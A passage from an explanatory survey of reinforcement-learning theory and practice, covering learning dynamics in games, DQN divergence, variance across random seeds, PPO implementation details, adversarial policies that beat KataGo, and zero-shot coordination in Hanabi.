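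The theorem also concerns continuous time and an unlimited future. For multiplicative weights, which updates in discrete steps, Andrade and colleagues proved only that it can carry out computations of limited length if the steps are small enough. The theorem rules out a general method for answering questions about what learning will eventually do, but a developer can still predict the next million updates by simulating them.

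It may still be possible to predict roughly where a path will end up. Hakim, Milionis and colleagues (2024) do this for a noisy version of replicator dynamics in *Swim till You Sink*. They draw an arrow from one combination of actions to another if a single player can make that switch without doing worse. A sink equilibrium is a set of combinations in which play can follow the arrows from any combination to any other but never leave the set.

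The stag hunt has two sinks, one where both players hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. If one hunts stag and the other hare, the stag hunter would gain 2 by switching and the hare hunter would gain 1. The method makes the probability of each switch proportional to its gain, so the pair ends up hunting hare with probability 2/3. If all four combinations are equally likely at the start, the players end with hare 58% of the time and with stag 42%. In matching pennies, all four combinations form a single sink, so the method predicts only that play will keep moving among them. The calculation is fast relative to the size of the payoff table, but with 20 players and two actions each, the table has more than a million combinations.

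### Exploration as a brake

The effect of forgetting in random games suggests that more random exploration could reduce cycles and chaos. If an action keeps yielding a payoff of u, its score settles at u/α, and the player chooses it with probability proportional to exp(u/T), where T = α/β. This is the softmax rule that many Q-learning agents use to explore, with T as the temperature. A higher temperature pulls every player towards random choice, which Sanders and colleagues describe as a damping force.

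Matching pennies shows how little damping can be enough. Suppose both players use multiplicative weights with step size η and forget at a rate of ηT. Close to equilibrium, each step multiplies the squared distance, measured in the log-odds of choosing heads, by

(1 − ηT)² + η².

With η = 0.01 and no forgetting, the distance grows by about 5% over 1,000 steps. With a temperature of T = 0.1, it shrinks to 39% of its starting value, and any temperature above about 0.005 makes it shrink. In 2023, Aamal Hussain, Francesco Belardinelli and Georgios Piliouras proved more generally that multi-agent Q-learning converges if the agents explore enough.

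Exploration does no harm in matching pennies because the equilibrium is already random. In other games, the players converge to a point where exploration makes each of them sometimes choose a worse action. If one action is worth 1 and the other 0, an agent picks the worse one 12% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and 27% of the time at a temperature of 1.

The formulas of Sanders and colleagues can be used to calculate how much payoff players forgo to make learning converge in large random games with unrelated payoffs. Let σ be the standard deviation of the expected payoffs of a player's different actions. Learning converges only if the temperature is at least σ√(p − 1), and at that temperature a player earns σ/√(p − 1) more than it would by choosing at random. This gain is σ with two players, a third of σ with ten, and a tenth of σ with 101. The best of 50 actions would typically be worth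 about 2.2σ more than the average one. In a game with many players, enough exploration to guarantee convergence therefore leaves the agents playing almost at random, and each could gain a great deal by switching to its best action.

Other kinds of randomness can have the opposite effect. Chakraborty, Agarwal and Chakraborty (2023) added mistakes to several learning rules in *Replicator-mutator dynamics of Rock-Paper-Scissors game*. Depending on the game and the pattern of mistakes, the players cycled or moved chaotically, or the mistakes suppressed chaos and led them to a Nash equilibrium.

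### Deep Q-networks

Most of the results so far concern averaged updates in games with a single state. Analysing such models can establish that payoffs and a learning rule are sufficient to cause cycles, even without neural networks or sampling noise, but not that a training run with finite steps, random exploration and bootstrapped targets will follow the same path. *New method to better understand much-employed self-learning Artificial Intelligence* (2019), from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, describes how Wolfram Barfuss and colleagues extended this approach to temporal-difference learning in games with several states. They too found cycles and unpredictable paths, but their method still removes the randomness by assuming that agents learn much more slowly than they act.

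Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2026), in *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same tools to actual training runs of independent deep Q-networks, which combine independent learning with DQN. Two agents played each of four matrix games, and in a fifth task, Simple Spread, three agents had to cover different landmarks without colliding. The estimates below are averages over eight seeds. A dimension near 0 suggests a fixed point, one near 1 a cycle, and a fractional value above 1 a strange attractor. The last column shows how much the parameters keep varying late in training.

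| Task | Largest Lyapunov exponent | Dimension | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | about 0 | 0.438 | 0.102 |
| Matching pennies | 0.039 | 1.154 | 2.351 |
| Stag hunt | about 0 | 0.628 | 0.553 |
| Chicken | about 0 | 0.760 | 0.118 |
| Simple Spread | about 0 | 0.441 | 0.956 |

Matching pennies stands out. Taken at face value, its exponent of 0.039 means that small differences double about every 18 steps, which is evidence of chaos by the paper's own criteria. Rudd-Jones and colleagues instead interpret the result as cycling, which fits the dimension better. Their method of estimating the exponent may explain the conflict. They find moments in a run when the parameters were nearly the same and measure how quickly the paths from those moments separate. Random exploration also drives these paths apart, so a positive estimate does not show that the learning rule itself is chaotic.

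The other rows are hard to interpret for a different reason. The prisoner's dilemma and Simple Spread have almost the same exponent and dimension, but the paper calls the first a stable fixed point and the second a noisy cycle. Only the variation in the parameters clearly separates them, and it is hard to compare between a small game and a task with larger networks.

The comparison with replicator dynamics is more informative. With small learning rates, tabular Q-learning and policy gradient roughly followed the replicator paths in the matrix games. Deep Q-networks often ended near the predicted points too, but with some important exceptions:

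- In matching pennies they moved in widening cycles, whereas replicator dynamics circle at a constant distance.
- In Chicken they drifted towards the aggressive action.
- In the prisoner's dilemma, agents that explored by occasionally choosing at random settled at one of two fixed points, although replicator dynamics lead only to mutual defection.

An analyst using the idealised model would therefore have predicted the general behaviour correctly in some of these games but the wrong outcome in others.

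Settings that leave the game unchanged also affected learning. In matching pennies, Rudd-Jones and colleagues varied the discount factor and the final rate of random exploration. The game has only one state, so the discount factor does not change which policies are in equilibrium, yet they report that cycling weakened as the discount factor approached 1. Their plots of single runs do not fully fit this pattern, since the clearest cycle appears at a discount factor of 0.99 with 5% exploration. At 0.5 with 40% exploration, the movement looked almost purely random.

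With no exploration at the end of training, they report that the agents reached a fixed point. Agents that never explore always take the action with the higher estimate, so unless the estimates are tied, two such agents repeat the same pair of actions and one of them loses every round. The fixed point therefore cannot be the usual equilibrium of matching pennies. A stable training curve in this game could be a worse sign than a cycle, because the average over a cycle may be close to equilibrium.

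Rudd-Jones and colleagues suggest using the exponent and the dimension as training signals to steer agents away from cycles, but they have not tested this. They acknowledge that their estimates may depend on how much early training they discard, and that they have no formal guarantee of what kind of attractor an algorithm's design will produce. Anyone who changes the game, the network or the exploration schedule therefore has to retrain the agents and measure the result.

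## Training experiments with one and with several agents

Developers routinely train neural agents that no convergence theorem covers. Experiments show how often this training fails, and whether algorithms derived from convergence proofs do better than others. Researchers have run many such experiments with single agents, some with 100 runs per task. Comparable experiments with several agents are rarer, partly because an agent's score with one set of opponents or partners may not predict its score with another.

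### How often deep Q-networks diverge

The deadly triad of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data can make value estimates grow without limit. Plaat recounts that most researchers therefore stayed for some time with linear approximators, which have better guarantees. DQN then learned to play Atari games using all three.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) tested how dangerous the combination is in practice by training 336 variants of DQN on 57 Atari games, three times each, for a total of more than 57,000 runs of about 20 million frames. The experiments clipped all rewards to between −1 and 1 and set γ to 0.99, so no correct Q-value could exceed 100 in absolute value. A run showed "soft divergence" if any of its estimates passed that limit.

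No run diverged without limit. Estimates often exceeded a million but typically fell back below 100 later. The two-state example of the deadly triad can behave the same way if it has a second parameter. Let the values of the two states be w(1 + u) and w(2 + u), and let the agent learn both w and u. With γ = 0.9 and equally frequent updates to both states, w grows at first, as in the original example. But a larger w makes u rise faster, and once u passes about 2.35, w starts to shrink towards zero.

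Soft divergence was common in plain Q-learning, which uses the same network for its estimates and its targets. It occurred in 61% of those runs, and the rate depended heavily on the settings:

| Change in plain Q-learning | Runs with soft divergence |
|---|---|
| Bootstrapping after 10 steps instead of 1 | 94% → 21% |
| Using a larger network | 53% → 67% |
| Replaying transitions with large errors more often | 52% → 77% |

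The first and last rows agree with the theory, since longer returns rely less on bootstrapping and selective replay makes the data more off-policy. The middle row contradicts van Hasselt and colleagues' initial guess that a bigger network would be more stable because it would behave more like a lookup table.

Target networks gave the lowest rates of soft divergence. In double Q-learning, which combines a target network with a correction for overestimated values, the rate was about 10% regardless of network size. With the correction but no target network, it was 33%. *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (Zhang, Yao and Whiteson, 2021) later proved that target networks can make several divergent linear algorithms converge, provided the algorithm also penalises large weights.

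These percentages are averages over the settings the experimenters chose, some of them extreme, so they do not estimate how often a typical system fails. Soft divergence usually went with low scores, but some runs with value estimates near 1,000 still played well because the estimates kept the actions in roughly the right order. The configuration with the best overall score used plain Q-learning without a target network, with ten-step returns and uniform replay.

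### Runs that differ only in their seed

Even if estimates stay bounded, two runs of the same program can end very differently. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, changing only the random seed. They then averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two average curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a statistical test of the difference between them gave p = 0.0016.

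Both groups used the same algorithm, so a sound test should give a p-value that small in only about one random split in 600. Either the split was unusual or the test gives false positives too often. The experiment still showed that averages of five runs can mislead, and *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out that every deep reinforcement learning paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer.

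In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, running PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method, 100 times each on 59 simulated control tasks. On one task, swinging up a pendulum, 30% of the PPO runs failed. At that rate, a researcher who ran PPO five times would have a 17% chance of seeing no failures. At the usual 95% confidence level, five successes in five runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 45%, while 100 successes in 100 runs lower that limit to 3%.

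Results are usually reported as a mean and standard error, which can hide such failures. Suppose that 70 of 100 runs score 800 and the other 30 score zero. The mean is 560 with a standard error of 37, although no run scored near 560. More runs would shrink the standard error without changing the share of failures. Tanaka and Mahmood therefore report the gap between the 5th and 95th percentile of runs, as a percentage of the possible range of scores. They also tested two versions of TD-MPC, which learns a model of the environment and plans with it.

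| Algorithm | Median score (48 tasks) | Gap between runs (21 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 28.9% | 29.3% |
| SAC | 26.4% | 19.9% |
| TD-MPC | 39.8% | 12.0% |
| TD-MPC2 | 40.7% | 18.2% |

The last column leaves out 27 tasks on which at least one algorithm scored below 20% even in its 95th-percentile run, because the gap between an algorithm's runs is also small when they all fail. TD-MPC varied least, but it failed in this way on 17 of the 48 tasks. In comparable experiments with image classifiers, the gap never exceeded 5%.

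A newer algorithm can perform much better than an older one and still vary nearly as much between runs. On five Atari games, the near-worst runs of Rainbow, a successor to DQN, generally beat DQN's near-best runs, but the gap between runs was 14% for Rainbow and 17% for DQN.

Tanaka and Mahmood also tried layer normalisation, which Gallici and colleagues had proved can stabilise off-policy TD learning under certain conditions. Normalising the networks narrowed the gap for PPO but left it mostly unchanged, or widened it, for SAC, which might have been expected to benefit more because it learns its values off-policy. This shows that the theorem is a poor guide to which algorithm will benefit, but doesn't refute it, since the theorem concerns convergence, not differences between runs.

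Fixing the random seed makes a training run repeatable, but it does not make the algorithm more reliable or show how it will perform with another seed. *GzDRL* (2026), which describes a deterministic robot simulator, reports that five PPO runs with the same seed produced identical learning curves on a hovering task, while the curves from five runs with different seeds varied widely.

### Comparing algorithms with few runs

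Differences between seeds also distort comparisons between algorithms. Suppose two identical algorithms each fail in 30% of runs, and a researcher runs each five times. In about 30% of such comparisons, one will have at least two more failures than the other. If a successful run scores 800 and a failed one scores zero, their average scores will then differ by at least 320 points.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues proposed plotting the whole distribution of scores and reporting confidence intervals for the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores. The interquartile mean is less sensitive to a few lucky or unlucky runs than the ordinary mean, which makes comparisons more stable. On a single task, however, an algorithm that fails in a quarter of its runs can have the same interquartile mean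 as one that never fails, so anyone predicting the next run needs the full distribution.

### What makes PPO work

The theory of PPO concerns its clipped objective, but experiments suggest that other parts of the code matter more. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) describes nine additions in the standard PPO implementation that Schulman and colleagues' paper barely mentions or leaves out. They include rescaling the rewards, normalising the observations and limiting the size of the gradient.

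Engstrom and colleagues tested four of the additions in all 16 combinations on two simulated walking robots. For each combination, they chose the best learning rate and trained agents with five seeds. PPO reached its highest scores only with reward scaling, a learning rate that falls during training and a particular way of setting the initial weights. They also gave similar additions to TRPO and removed them from PPO, which changed performance far more than switching between the two algorithms did. According to Rawat's summary, PPO performs just as well without clipping, and TRPO matches PPO once it has the same additions.

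Even with clipping, the policy can move outside the clipping range. Each round of updates starts with the new policy equal to the old one, so clipping has no effect on the first gradient step, and a large first step can overshoot the range. In Engstrom and colleagues' runs, the largest change in an action's probability regularly exceeded the intended limit, although the average change in the policy stayed small when they had tuned the settings well.

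This weakens the link between PPO's theorems and its performance. For example, the standard code divides each reward by a running estimate of how much returns vary. If that estimate falls from 10 to 2 during training, a raw reward of 10 becomes 5 instead of 1. A proof that assumes fixed rewards does not cover this code, although the scaling is part of why it works.

Seemingly minor programming choices can also change the problem that the agent solves. Rawat gives time limits as an example. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for each step it stays upright, so that its state has a value of 100 at γ = 0.99. If the simulation stops after 1,000 steps and the code treats this as the end of the task, the target for the final step is 1 instead of 100. Bootstrapping then carries the error back to earlier steps.

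Henderson and colleagues had already found large effects of this kind. Three published implementations of TRPO, run with networks of the same size, averaged 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, PPO scored 2,790 when its policy network had two layers of 64 units, but 61 when it had layers of 400 and 300 units. Retuning other settings might have raised the larger network's score. Still, an algorithm's success with one implementation and network is weak evidence that it will succeed with another.

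### Networks that lose the ability to learn

Several convergence proofs assume that a network can fit each new set of targets as well as it fitted the first. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues reported that ordinary training can gradually destroy this ability. They trained networks on a long sequence of two-class image-classification tasks. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a linear model achieves. They found a similar decline when PPO controlled a simulated ant on ground whose friction kept changing. Regularly resetting a small fraction of the least-used units largely prevented the decline.

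Agents that learn together also face changing targets, so the same decline could affect them. Dohare and colleagues did not test this, but the possibility is a reason to be careful when extrapolating from the first part of a long training run.

### A theory that does predict success

The experiments so far might suggest that theory cannot tell which tasks a deep learner will master. Cassidy Laidlaw, Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan give a counterexample in *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023). They start from a simple planning method that tries every sequence of k actions, continues each with random play, and takes the first action of the sequence with the best average result. Let A be the number of actions and m the number of random continuations that the method needs per sequence. The effective horizon is the smallest value, over all k, of

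k + log m / log A.

A task's difficulty grows exponentially with this number and need not depend on how long the task lasts.

In a task with 20 left-or-right decisions, if every correct decision earns 1, a few dozen random continuations are enough to show which first move is better, and the effective horizon is around 6. If only a perfect sequence earns anything, an agent that makes the right first move and then plays randomly will succeed about once in 500,000 attempts, and the effective horizon is about 20.

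Random play can also be misleading. Suppose an agent can take a safe reward of 1 or step onto a bridge, where three correct moves give a reward of 10 and any mistake gives −10. With random play on the bridge, the expected reward is −7.5, which looks worse than the safe reward. Only a search that covers the step onto the bridge and all three moves finds the better choice.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea on 155 tasks from common benchmarks. In every task, the same action in the same state always has the same result, and the tasks are small enough to store in tables, so they could calculate the effective horizon and compare it with the performance of PPO and DQN. Earlier theoretical bounds were poor predictors of which tasks the algorithms would learn, and bounds based on the effective horizon were considerably better. Deep reinforcement learning tended to succeed when the action that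 looks best under random play is also the best action overall.

Unlike a convergence theorem, this kind of theory mainly describes the task rather than the learning rule. Its main practical limitation is that calculating the effective horizon exactly requires a complete table of the task, which developers of large systems do not have. It also covers only one agent. With several agents, the value of random play for one depends on what the others do, so a task that is easy at the start of training can become hard as the others learn.

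### Cooperative teams

Experiments with several agents have also favoured simple methods. Independent or lightly modified PPO has no general convergence guarantee in cooperative games, and many researchers had assumed it needed too much data to compete with specialised algorithms. In 2022 Chao Yu and colleagues tested it on four sets of cooperative tasks, including StarCraft battles and the card game Hanabi. Multi-agent PPO often matched or beat the specialised methods in both final score and data efficiency. As with single agents, its success depended on details such as how the program normalises values and how often it reuses each batch of data.

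Methods that are guaranteed in theory to improve when agents update one after another have also done well. Yifan Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared these methods with multi-agent PPO and with QMIX, which combines the agents' Q-values, on six sets of tasks. They reported better results for the methods with the guarantee, especially in teams whose members have different abilities or roles. This is the clearest case of a method with a guarantee beating a similar one without it. But the trained networks do not meet the guarantee's assumptions, so the comparison cannot show that the guarantee caused the better results.

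Reporting practices make such comparisons harder to trust. In 2022, Rihab Gorsane and colleagues reviewed 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent learning and found that the papers evaluated algorithms and reported results inconsistently. Wong, Bäck and colleagues surveyed the field in *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and concluded that many studies rely on unrealistic assumptions or do not generalise to other settings. Cooperative benchmarks also usually score a team whose members trained together, so a high score is weak evidence of how well one of them would do with a new partner.

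### Games with hidden information

Two-player zero-sum games allow a stricter test, because exploitability measures a policy against its worst possible opponent. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, used it to compare seven algorithms in games where players cannot see everything. Three of the algorithms are neural versions of tabular methods with convergence proofs:

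- NFSP is based on fictitious play.
- PSRO is based on the double oracle method. In each round it finds an equilibrium among the policies collected so far and adds a best response to that equilibrium.
- ESCHER is based on counterfactual regret minimisation.

Another three are general-purpose policy gradient methods: PPO, its variant PPG, and magnetic mirror descent (MMD). MMD maximises expected reward minus two penalties, one for moving far from the current policy and one for moving far from a fixed reference policy, such as random play. The seventh, R-NaD, is a more specialised policy gradient method that also uses regularisation.

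The five games were a version of liar's dice, two versions of tic-tac-toe and two of the board game Hex. The tic-tac-toe and Hex games are played on small boards, and neither player can see the other's pieces. A player can face between 6 million and 27 million different situations, compared with fewer than 1,000 in Leduc poker, where many earlier papers measured exploitability. Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that calculates exploitability exactly in these larger games, usually within 90 seconds.

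They first tried 50 settings of each algorithm in every game, with three seeds per setting, for a total of 5,250 runs. They then reran the five best settings for each combination of algorithm and game with ten new seeds per setting, which added 1,750 runs. The new seeds matter because the best of 50 settings will have scored well partly by luck. Each run lasted ten million steps.

The general-purpose policy gradient methods had the lowest exploitability overall and performed about as well as one another. NFSP and R-NaD came close in some games but usually did worse. ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game, and PSRO in most. In the four board games, PSRO's median exploitability across its 50 settings was between 0.98 and 1. Since a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, an opponent playing the best response to PSRO's strategy would win nearly every game. With some seeds, though, PSRO found an exact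 equilibrium in the standard version of Hex.

The policy gradient methods were still far from equilibrium in some games. MMD's approximate exploitability was about 0.14 in standard hidden tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in the harder version of Hex, closely matching the figures in the original MMD paper. In a game without draws, an exploitability of 0.20 means that the best opponent would win 60% of the time.

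Tabular methods did much better in the same games. In the four board games, a version of counterfactual regret minimisation reduced exploitability to about 0.001 or less within 512 passes. The comparison is uneven, because the tabular method knows the rules and works through the whole game on each pass, while the neural agents learned from a limited amount of play. Even so, the results show that the method with a proven guarantee works very well when its assumptions hold, and that much of its advantage disappears in the neural version.

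The best-performing settings are also consistent with theory. Policy gradient methods often include an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping the policy random. Rudolph and colleagues found that exploitability was lowest on average when the weight of this bonus was between 0.05 and 0.2, whereas the defaults in seven popular software libraries range from 0 to 0.01. Those defaults come largely from single-agent tasks. In zero-sum games, extra randomness can damp cycles, as it does in matching pennies. Earlier comparisons may therefore have understated PPO's performance by running it with too little randomness.

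### How much the proofs matter

The comparison in hidden-information games tested whether a proof about a tabular algorithm is a good reason to choose a neural algorithm derived from it, and in these games it was not. The tabular algorithm behind PSRO needs an exact best response in every round, which a neural network trained for a limited time does not supply. Training longer in each round leaves fewer rounds within the same budget, and when Rudolph and colleagues tried longer rounds, the results were no better. Since the comparison was not between algorithms with a guarantee and algorithms without one, it does not show that convergence proofs matter little in practice.

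Theory may also have contributed to the success of the simpler methods. Rudolph and colleagues took their starting value for the entropy bonus, 0.05, from research on MMD, which builds on theoretical work on regularisation. Proofs for policy gradients have also started to catch up with the experiments. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) proves that, with one such method, some policy reached during training comes close to an equilibrium of a game with an added bonus for randomness. That policy need not be the last one reached or an equilibrium of the original game.

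The evidence is also narrow. Rudolph and colleagues stress that four of their five games are similar and that they tested only one algorithm from each of the three families derived from convergent algorithms, although dozens of variants exist. Because they expected policy gradients to perform best, they published every run and all the details of their tuning. Preliminary tests suggested that all the algorithms would keep improving after ten million steps, so the ranking might change with longer training.

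Most benchmarks are also biased, because researchers tend to keep using tasks on which at least some algorithms make progress. A task on which every method fails is less useful for comparing them. Success rates on benchmarks therefore probably overstate how often the same algorithms would succeed on a new task, and a worst-case theorem remains relevant when an opponent can choose the situation.

Finally, Rudolph and colleagues could select good settings because they could calculate exploitability exactly. In larger games, developers have to rely on matches between agents, which can rank the agents wrongly. Suppose one agent always plays rock and another always plays scissors. The first wins every match between them, yet both are as exploitable as possible. An agent that chooses among the three moves with equal probability only breaks even on average against both agents, but no opponent can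 exploit it.

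## Trained systems facing new opponents and partners

Developers often judge a finished system by its results against rival programs, earlier versions of itself or the teammates it trained with. Those results can be excellent even though another opponent would beat the system almost every time, or another teammate would bring its score close to zero. Researchers have shown both failures in systems that were among the best in their games.

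### An attack on KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by self-play and combines a neural network with a tree search. The amount of search is measured in visits per move, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines. By the paper's estimate, KataGo with 4,096 visits per move is already much stronger than the best human players.

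The adversary could make only legal moves. It could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the weights. It played against frozen copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo instead of imitating it. When searching ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after using 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's training. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. A simple restriction on passing stopped this completely, so Wang and colleagues trained a second adversary against the protected version. This one lured KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captured it. It also worked against KataGo without the restriction:

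| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary used only 600 visits. More search helps KataGo but isn't a practical defence, because ten million visits can take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Training the second adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

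Match results are circular: the adversaries beat KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and human amateurs beat both adversaries. The weakness is also simple enough that one of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned to exploit it from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often dropped only one move before the capture.

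### Why self-play left the weakness in place

Go is a two-player zero-sum game, so an equilibrium policy would hold any opponent to an average win rate of 50% if the players alternated colours. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the opponent's 97.3% win rate against KataGo at 4,096 visits is an average score of about 0.95. KataGo's exploitability at that setting was therefore at least about 0.95, out of a maximum of 1.

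This does not contradict the convergence theorems for zero-sum games, because they do not cover KataGo's training. The theorem for fictitious play, for example, requires exact best responses, but KataGo's network only approximates good play.

Self-play scores cannot reveal such a weakness, because every program breaks even against an identical copy. Self-play training may also do little to correct it. Suppose a program misjudges a type of position that comes up in one self-play game in 100,000. Correcting the error would change the result of at most that one game in 100,000, but an opponent that knows about the error can try to steer every game into such positions. Fitted Q-iteration has a similar problem when its data cover some situations poorly.

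A replica of AlphaZero had the same problem as KataGo. Wang and colleagues report that Finbarr Timbers and colleagues trained an opponent that won 90% of games against the replica when the replica played without search, and 65% when it searched with 800 visits.

### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with the ring attack under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new KataGo network that used only 32 visits. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested whether this defence and two others could withstand newly trained adversaries.

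Another defence ran for nine rounds. In each round, a version of KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary, and the adversary then learned to beat the new version. The last defence was a newly trained Go program that used a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network, in case that type of network had caused the weakness.

| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits | Attack's win rate |
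|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 network | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 network | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| More attack positions, May 2024 network | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, and a rule against repeating a position then stops KataGo from recapturing. The other attacks are variations on the ring. People can easily learn to handle all of them, but networks that learned to resist one were still vulnerable to the next.

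The defences did make attacks harder. According to *Beyond the Board*, the research institute FAR.AI's online summary of the work, the ring attack on the December 2023 network won only 27% of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits. The separately trained adversary in the nine-round experiment won 4% at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took few resources, and they think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work.

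Neither failed attacks nor ordinary use can prove that a trained system has no weaknesses. The final defender in the nine-round experiment beat all eight earlier adversaries, so anyone who had tested it only against those would have judged it nearly safe. Go players had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had previously exploited the weaknesses they found.

Tseng and colleagues tested no KataGo network newer than May 2024, so they did not measure how vulnerable later versions are. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method for finding such flaws with less computation. It searches for a varied set of situations in which a given policy performs badly, without training an opponent.

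### Pluribus

Strong play against new opponents is possible without an equilibrium guarantee. One example is Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit Texas hold'em that Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm presented in 2019. It learned by self-play, using a form of counterfactual regret minimisation, whose equilibrium guarantee for two players does not extend to six. Even an exact equilibrium would offer limited protection with six players, because several opponents can deviate at once and players may be following different equilibria.

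Pluribus played 10,000 hands of poker against five professionals at a time. After a statistical correction for luck, it won an average of 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets. Its search may have helped, because it allowed for opponents switching among several strategies later in the hand instead of assuming they would stick to one.

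Pluribus's results against professionals are good evidence of how it would do on average against similar players, but they do not establish a limit on how much the best possible opponents could win. Brown and Sandholm did not release the program, so outside researchers could not train adversaries against it as they did with KataGo. Pluribus shows that self-play among many players can succeed where the equilibrium proof fails. However, it stored its strategy in tables that grouped similar situations, so it provides no evidence about players that are neural networks.

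### The lever game

A system playing with partners can fail even if nobody is trying to beat it. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two players who cannot communicate each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, both receive its reward, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9.

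Two agents that train together will learn to pull the same 1-point lever and score 1 every time. But nothing in the game distinguishes the nine levers, so the choice depends on chance events during training. If two agents come from separate runs, they pick the same lever with probability 1/9, and their expected score is only about 0.11. Someone who knows the game and the algorithm perfectly can predict that each pair will score 1, but not which lever it will use. Testing agents only with the partners they trained with would never reveal the problem.

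The best choice with an unknown partner is the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that both players can single out. Hu and colleagues designed a training method, other-play, that finds it. During training, each agent plays with a partner whose view of the game has been relabelled at random in a way that leaves the rules unchanged. In symbols, it maximises

E [ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ],

where π₁ and π₂ are the two agents' policies, J is their expected return, and φ is a random relabelling. Any particular 1-point lever now matches only one time in nine, for an expected reward of 0.11, while relabelling leaves the 0.9 lever where it is. Hu and colleagues proved that if all designers use other-play, none can do better by switching to another method, and no other such arrangement pays more. The proof assumes that actions and states have no meaningful labels, and that the designers know the game's symmetries.

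### Separate training runs in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see one another's cards but not their own. They give each other a limited number of hints about colour or rank and try to play cards in the right order, for a maximum score of 25. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) proposed it as a benchmark with two tasks, playing with partners from the same training run and playing with unknown ones.

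Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods. The base method, SAD, is a form of deep Q-learning for cooperative games. One variant adds the auxiliary task of predicting whether each card is safe to play or discard.

| Method | Score with its training partner | Score with other agents trained by the same method |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
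| SAD with the auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores with training partners differ by at most 0.16, so they do not predict the large differences in the last column. The low scores came from incompatible conventions. For instance, one SAD agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but another interpreted the same hint as "play your second card".

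Symmetry explains only part of the problem. The auxiliary task involves no relabelling, yet it helped more than other-play did. The 12 agents also differed in both network architecture and seed, and agents that differ less can play better together. One previously released agent, which Hu and colleagues selected for its compatibility, averaged 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in seed.

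Even that result did not carry over to people. The researchers asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with the released agent and one with their best other-play agent. The released agent averaged 9.15 and the other-play agent 15.75. The test was small, but the other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on only three.

Other-play requires designers to specify the game's symmetries, which in Hanabi are the ways of swapping the colours. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by training a chain of agents, each of which learns to play with the one before it. Hu and colleagues had tried a similar idea without success, but Cui and colleagues trained the whole chain at the same time and obtained competitive results when their agents were paired with independently trained ones.

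### Human and human-like partners

Tests with people are slow and hard to repeat, so Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built artificial partners from over 100,000 two-player Hanabi games played on one website. These "human proxies" first learned to imitate the players, then improved through reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from human play. Other researchers may train their agents on only 1,858 of these games. A team that makes three mistakes scores zero, a stricter rule than Hu and colleagues used.

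| Agent playing with a human proxy | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | 21.04 | 22 |
| Trained to partner an imitation of human play | 19.41 | 20 |
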